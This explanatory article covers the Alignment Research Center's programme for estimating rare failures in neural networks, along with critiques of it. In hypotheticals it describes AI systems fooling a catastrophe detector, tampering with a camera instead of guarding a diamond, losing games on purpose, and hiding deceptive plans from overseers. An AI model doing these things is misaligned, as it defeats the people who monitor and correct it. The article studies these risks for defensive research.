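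ARC divides the problem into two parts. In the first, the estimator receives an explanation π and must match sampling for every possible v, on average over random W. In the second, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces v by adjusting the weights slightly after each small batch of examples so that the network imitates some target function. Another algorithm must then write π from the full training record, in time proportional to the record's length. This is the "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle for this network.

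Cumulant propagation isn't suitable here because it drops the high-order cumulants, which are small with random weights but are the largest for some choices of v. Let f(x) be the input to the output activation, which we take to be a ReLU, and suppose that training has made f close to the product x₁x₂x₃ of three inputs. This product has mean 0, variance 1 and third-order cumulant 0, like a standard Gaussian variable. An estimator that tracks cumulants up to the third order therefore returns the Gaussian answer, 0.399, while the true average output is 0.254. The fourth-order cumulant is 24, and adding its term changes the estimate to 0. Adding the next nonzero term, for the sixth order, changes it to about 5.

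So ARC instead describes f as a sum of Hermite polynomials in all n₀ inputs. The coefficients of degree 1 form a list of n₀ numbers, those of degree 2 form an n₀ × n₀ table, and those of degree d form a d-dimensional table, or tensor. ARC names these tensors after the Hebrew letter shin (ש). For the product x₁x₂x₃, the only nonzero entries are in the degree 3 tensor, at the positions indexed by 1, 2 and 3 in some order.

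One can calculate the cumulants of f from these tensors. Suppose that f has only a list b of degree-1 coefficients and a table A of degree-2 coefficients:

f = Σ bᵢxᵢ + ½ Σ Aᵢⱼ(xᵢxⱼ − δᵢⱼ),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. Then f has mean 0, and its next two cumulants are

variance = Σ bᵢ² + ½ Σ Aᵢⱼ²,
third-order cumulant = 3 Σ bᵢAᵢⱼbⱼ + Σ AᵢⱼAⱼₖAₖᵢ.

Each term links copies of b and A by summing over the indices they share. Physicists call this a tensor network, and computing its value "contracting" it. The k-th cumulant is the sum over all ways of linking k copies into one connected network. A general f has tensors of every degree, so these sums are infinite.

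There are thus two things to calculate, the tensors and the sums. ARC's method receives the tensors as advice in the explanation π, which may be about as long as v, which has n₁ entries. ARC finds that all the necessary tensors fit if 1/ε² is less than n₁. With 100 inputs, for example, the tensors up to degree 3 have about 1.01 million entries in total, which fit easily if the hidden layer has several million neurons. The tensors depend on both W and v, so whoever writes the advice must have seen both. ARC believes an algorithm could learn the tensors alongside SGD. This is plausible because f is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so every change to v changes the tensors by a proportional amount.

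The sums remain unsolved. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the algorithm has enough time to approximate them by brute force. If the layer is merely large, the algorithm has to skip most tensor networks. ARC proposes that a tensor network contributes much only if every tensor in it has a large operator norm, which measures how far the tensor can stretch a vector. The algorithm can therefore abandon a contraction when it finds a tensor with a small norm. ARC reported "substantial partial progress" in 2025. It also assumes that the last step, from the cumulants of f to the average output, can be done, but in the product example simply adding more terms would fail.

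Even a complete theoretical solution for the two-layer network might be slower than sampling in practice, because the algorithm is likely to be complicated. It also wouldn't cover deeper networks, hidden layers of ordinary width, training in both layers, or inputs that aren't Gaussian. Since then, the Alignment Research Center has written on its blog about AlgZoo, random MLPs and products of random functions, but has announced no further result on the two-layer network.

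### Recording structure as training adds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a plan for deeper networks but no algorithm, and it compares the plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so the estimator for random networks is the base case. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each step of gradient descent, so that the advice always identifies the high-order dependencies the estimator has to track.

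Mike Winer, a researcher at ARC, described the whole plan in 2026 in an overview for ARC:

1. Monitor training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Convert the structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs, to estimate something that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
4. Train the model to lower that estimate.

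The advice might describe a distribution of weights, more structured than independent Gaussians, from which the trained weights look like a random draw. For example, suppose each weight in a 1,000 × 1,000 layer is random noise with variance 2/1,000 plus a small term 10uᵢvⱼ, where u and v are lists of 1,000 numbers, each 1/√1,000 or −1/√1,000. The added term changes each weight by 0.01, less than a quarter of the typical noise of 0.045, so it would be hard to see in any single weight. But it raises the variance of the layer's output in the direction u from about 2 to about 102. Two lists of 1,000 signs describe the added term, and an estimator needs only the variance of the million noise values.

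Cumulant propagation uses the actual weights, so its covariances would already include this pattern. But training can align patterns in successive layers so that the high-order cumulants the method drops are no longer small. The advice would identify which of these cumulants the estimator needs to consider.

ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. A network could begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but hard to reverse) to its own weights, then use the result as its real parameters. The structure that matters would then be in the result, and the weights themselves might have no pattern that anyone could describe.

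### Short descriptions and running time

Winer favours compression as a way to write advice, and a structured distribution of weights is one form of it. Any strange property makes a network more compressible in principle. If one in a million random settings of the weights has the property, one could list all of those settings and identify a network by its place in the list, which takes about 20 bits fewer than writing out its weights. But nobody could ever compile the list, a problem that Kolmogorov complexity ignores because it counts only a program's length, not its running time.

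Sophistication separates structure from noise by describing a set in which the weights look like a random member. In the example above, the set would be all matrices with that pattern plus any noise of the right size. Treating the network as a typical member of this unusual family would make it easier to analyze, and methods like cumulant propagation might then work.

Winer uses AlphaZero, a neural network that learned board games by playing against itself, to show why running time matters. AlphaZero had no training data, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed can reproduce all of its weights. But that program has to repeat the entire training run, which makes it useless to an estimator with limited time. Progressively longer programs might produce the weights faster, ending with a plain copy of the weights. Winer suggests that the advice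 might consist of such a series.

Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. That includes the two-layer network, whose sums are unsolved. So the part of the plan that distinguishes trained networks from random ones still relies on an analogy with compression that no one has turned into a working estimator.

### Training against rare failures

An event that never occurs during ordinary training gives SGD no signal to change the weights that cause it. Suppose a dangerous event has a probability of one in 100 million and a loss of one million. It adds 0.01 to the average loss, but a million training examples have only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. A good mechanistic estimate of the loss would include the 0.01 from the start. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest that, with further work, their method could make training much more efficient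 when rare events dominate the loss. Their trial, in which a small network learned to imitate a random one, included no rare events.

ARC also wants to search for the most dangerous inputs by adjusting the input distribution to raise the estimated probability of catastrophe, while adjusting the model to lower that probability. The distribution may have to include inputs that nobody can produce. ARC's example is a model that behaves catastrophically when given the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A mechanistic estimator might still be able to predict the model's response to those factors, even though nobody can test the model on them.

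All of this requires a program that recognises catastrophes, and a sufficiently capable model might find ways to fool it. ARC proposes to address this with mechanistic anomaly detection. If researchers know why a model's outputs normally look safe, they can flag an output that looks safe for some other reason and train the model to avoid such outputs too. Winer writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC has mostly set it aside while working on why models get low loss.

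### The cost of finding an explanation

Finding an explanation could be much harder than training the network. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on the presumption of independence and returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, discusses two assumptions behind the programme. He says the first, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is very likely true. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

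His main evidence is the history of mathematics and physics, where people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and explained nearly all of them by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complex behaviour, so ARC hopes it can also find the explanations. The analogy is loose because mathematicians choose which patterns to work on, and some patterns went unexplained for centuries after they were found.

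For large models, the most important factor is how quickly the computation needed to find an explanation grows. If finding an explanation took time proportional to the square of the training time, then making training a million times longer would make finding the explanation take a trillion times longer. Christiano says ARC is prepared to abandon any method that scales worse than training. One commenter called the programme a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that it might well fail but that this had little to do with P and NP. ARC needs a fast way to explain only the networks that a training process produces, not every possible network, and it can use the record of that process.

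David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, raises the related problem in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that an explaining algorithm has limited compute and may use it on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned from its training data that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but nothing that connects the two. An explanation that derived both facts from gravity would look better by most measures. But an algorithm rewarded for finding such connections might use all its compute rediscovering Newton's physics and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

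We could direct the effort by starting from the program that recognises catastrophes. We would treat the model and that program as one large network, ask why it almost never outputs "catastrophe", and work backwards to the parts of the model that affect the answer. Matolcsi says that much of ARC's theoretical work in his last half year assumed such a program, but ARC had no method for working backwards from it.

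### Facts that the weights don't explain

Memorised facts, such as that "Obama" tends to follow "Barack", are explained by the outside world, not by the network's weights. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities and thinks they are where ARC's project is most likely to fail.

An explanation has to take some of these facts as given, but not too freely. If it could also assume, as a brute fact about the data, that the model behaves well whenever it is prompted to, we couldn't use the explanation to tell whether the good behaviour would last. Matolcsi sees no clear line between the facts an explanation may assume and those it must explain, and doubts that a single loss function for explanations could draw one.

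The difficulty is greater when a model uses outside tools, such as Python or internet search, because its success then depends partly on how Python works and what websites contain. According to Matolcsi, ARC's answer is that the explanation needs to include only as much about the world as the model has learned. He never understood how this fits with the aim of explaining the model's real success rate, which also depends on things the model hasn't learned.

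Explanations that refer to goals cause a similar problem. A shopper can expect food on the shelves because the shop employs competent people to stock them, without knowing anything about the deliveries. Any short explanation of a world full of people and AI systems will include steps like this. But consider an AI system that guards a diamond. If we explain the security camera's picture only by the system's competence at keeping a diamond in the picture, we can't tell whether the system protected the diamond or tampered with the camera.

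A participant in the discussion defended ARC's hope that an explanation trained the same way as the model would take the same facts as given. Nobody tells SGD which facts to memorise either, yet the model ends up with a workable mixture. Deception would not be among the facts taken as given, because a model's reasons for deceiving are themselves in the network. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded, because SGD only has to learn what improves predictions, while the explaining algorithm must reliably uncover a hidden plan that has no effect on the model's performance during training, without wasting effort on everything else that has no effect.

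Jacob Hilton's first reply was that the programme doesn't depend on any one application. He argued that a formal framework for heuristic arguments would probably be useful for something if people could convincingly apply it to neural networks, and that estimating rare failures is mainly a way to test the framework. Matolcsi agreed that such a framework would be exciting but said that researchers would still need an answer about empirical regularities, unless they explained specific networks one at a time.

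In 2025, after discussing the question with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic application can avoid it, because any realistic model that might be dangerous will have learned from real data. The only exception he could think of was estimating the probability of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs, and he didn't find that compelling. He still thought empirical regularities were no harder than the formal problems and would be easier to tackle once ARC had a working notion of explanation, but he now considered it worth working on both at once. In 2026, a researcher who had since returned to ARC said it had "much clearer answers to most of these questions" than a year earlier. ARC has not yet tested any of these answers on a trained network.

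### Inputs known only from examples

Developers know what people type into a language model only through examples. To construct a formula for the inputs, they can train a generator, a network that turns random noise into realistic inputs. They can then treat the generator and the model as a single network with random noise as its input. But the generator is also trained, so its weights contain empirical regularities too, and the estimator has to account for both networks.

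Winer proposes learning the distribution of inputs from examples and analysing the model mechanistically. Suppose a model fails when its single input x exceeds 4, and x is Gaussian with variance 1 and an unknown mean whose true value is 0. The true failure rate is about 32 in a million, so 10,000 examples will most likely include no failures. If we instead use the examples to estimate the mean and calculate how often x exceeds 4, the typical error is about 4 per cent of the true rate.

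The gain comes from knowing beforehand that x is Gaussian. If x had heavier tails, the estimate could be many times too low. Gaussian models of logits likewise did badly in the experiment with rare tokens. Winer accepts that some assumption about the possible distributions is probably necessary. For harder cases, he suggests assuming that the inputs come from a generator of a certain depth with random parameters.

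He defends the use of samples here by arguing that the model's inputs, unlike its weights, have not been optimised to mislead people. Training has heavily optimised the weights to look good to people, and perhaps to deceive them, but measuring how often people ask for homework help, for example, does not carry that danger. He makes an exception for data that someone has deliberately poisoned. Inputs that an attacker chooses to trigger a known failure would be another exception.

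### Obfuscated weights and the training record

ARC plans to watch training partly because indistinguishability obfuscation, if it exists, could hide a network's workings from anyone who sees only the finished weights. There is no evidence that ordinary training obfuscates networks this thoroughly, but ARC wants a method that would work even in this worst case.

Every time the model learned a new fact or rule, the explaining algorithm would add it to the advice. In Winer's example, a model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If its overseers don't know about the ozone damage, they can't see the harm in a plan to use the chemical, but an estimator with that fact in its advice could detect it. Some people have told ARC that this amounts to training a second model known to be honest, which Winer considers very loosely correct.

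Explaining a model by following its training offers little help with models that already exist, because the developer must run the explaining algorithm from the start of training. Matolcsi points out that a company might be building everything on a model it had trained years before, so ARC would have to ask it to start again. The algorithm must also run during pre-training, when a language model learns only to predict the next token. The explanation at that stage would have to be general enough to become an explanation of any particular behaviour later, which Matolcsi finds daunting.

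Winer suspects that such a record of training is connected to the short programs he wants to use as advice. Training produces the network, so a good record of how the weights acquired their structure might also be a good compressed description of them. ARC doesn't yet understand the connection.

### Explanations that people can't read

ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be as long as the network and no easier for people to read. It thinks most of the structure in a trained network will be far too complicated for a person to understand. The explanation is written for an algorithm, which uses it to produce numbers.

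In Christiano's example of a chess program, an estimator with a good explanation should predict how often the program wins from a given position against a given opponent, using less computation than playing the games. It should also help find positions in which the program plays badly. If the program deliberately lost in some situations, its estimated chance of winning those games would fall, though the estimator's output would never describe the program as trying or not trying. The explanation wouldn't teach anyone chess, and one could extract the rules from it only by asking a precise question whose answer was the rules.

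Whether this counts as an explanation depends on what one wants from it. A copy of the network's weights is as long and unreadable as the advice, and it explains nothing. Unlike the copy, the advice should let an estimator answer many questions with less computation than it would need with the weights alone. This is a demanding test, but passing it doesn't give people the understanding they usually expect from an explanation, such as a reason they could check for themselves. They could check the estimates for common events by sampling, but they would have to trust the estimator on events too rare to sample.

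Other researchers are more hopeful that people can understand large networks directly. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the start-up Goodfire examined 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 307,200 neurons. He concluded that about 70 per cent have one main meaning, whereas in 2023 he could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the model's neurons. He also reinterpreted an image-recognition neuron that had seemed to respond to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars as a detector of pointed objects.

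Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that interpreting individual neurons could guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron that looks harmless might combine with others to do something dangerous. The same difficulty appeared in AlgZoo, where ARC understood 5 of a network's 16 neurons but still couldn't estimate its accuracy. Readable neurons could still help ARC find the structure it needs for the advice.

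### Christiano's return and ARC's current plans

Christiano intends to spend the six months after his return mainly on ARC's research, and Hilton will remain vice-president of research. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its technical work as possible with language models. It is now looking for explanations of computations whose inputs and outputs are exactly defined, and would then move on to things that people can observe and define fairly easily. The hardest stage concerns facts that people can't observe directly, such as whether the diamond is really in the vault, and Christiano says his ideas for it are far from complete. Winer thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what behaviour to train for.

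Christiano acknowledged that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. One commenter replied that a private program had already calculated the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter network from its weights, and that the result matched the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. Sampling has error, so a match this close suggests that the calculation described the sampled results instead of predicting them. The program isn't public, so others can't check this.

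Paul Christiano puts the chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent. He also expects that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months. He thinks it is still worth trying because he gives existing methods for controlling AI systems a 20 to 30 per cent chance of breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman, which would leave researchers little time to invent a replacement. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) also warned that the danger could be very near. He sits on the OpenAI board's safety committee while running ARC.

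There seems to be no systematic assessment of the programme by anyone outside ARC. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project helped fund the work on random networks, which shows some outside confidence in the research but doesn't amount to an assessment of the larger plan. The most detailed criticism comes from Matolcsi, who left ARC because he had come to doubt the agenda. He reported that his colleagues usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success, and put his own estimate at about zero. He compared ARC's work to building a bridge across the Atlantic, with one team laying bricks in Liverpool and another laying the road in New York. He still thought the work might produce a useful technique, and said he would be extremely impressed by a single method that explained several small networks trained on different tasks.
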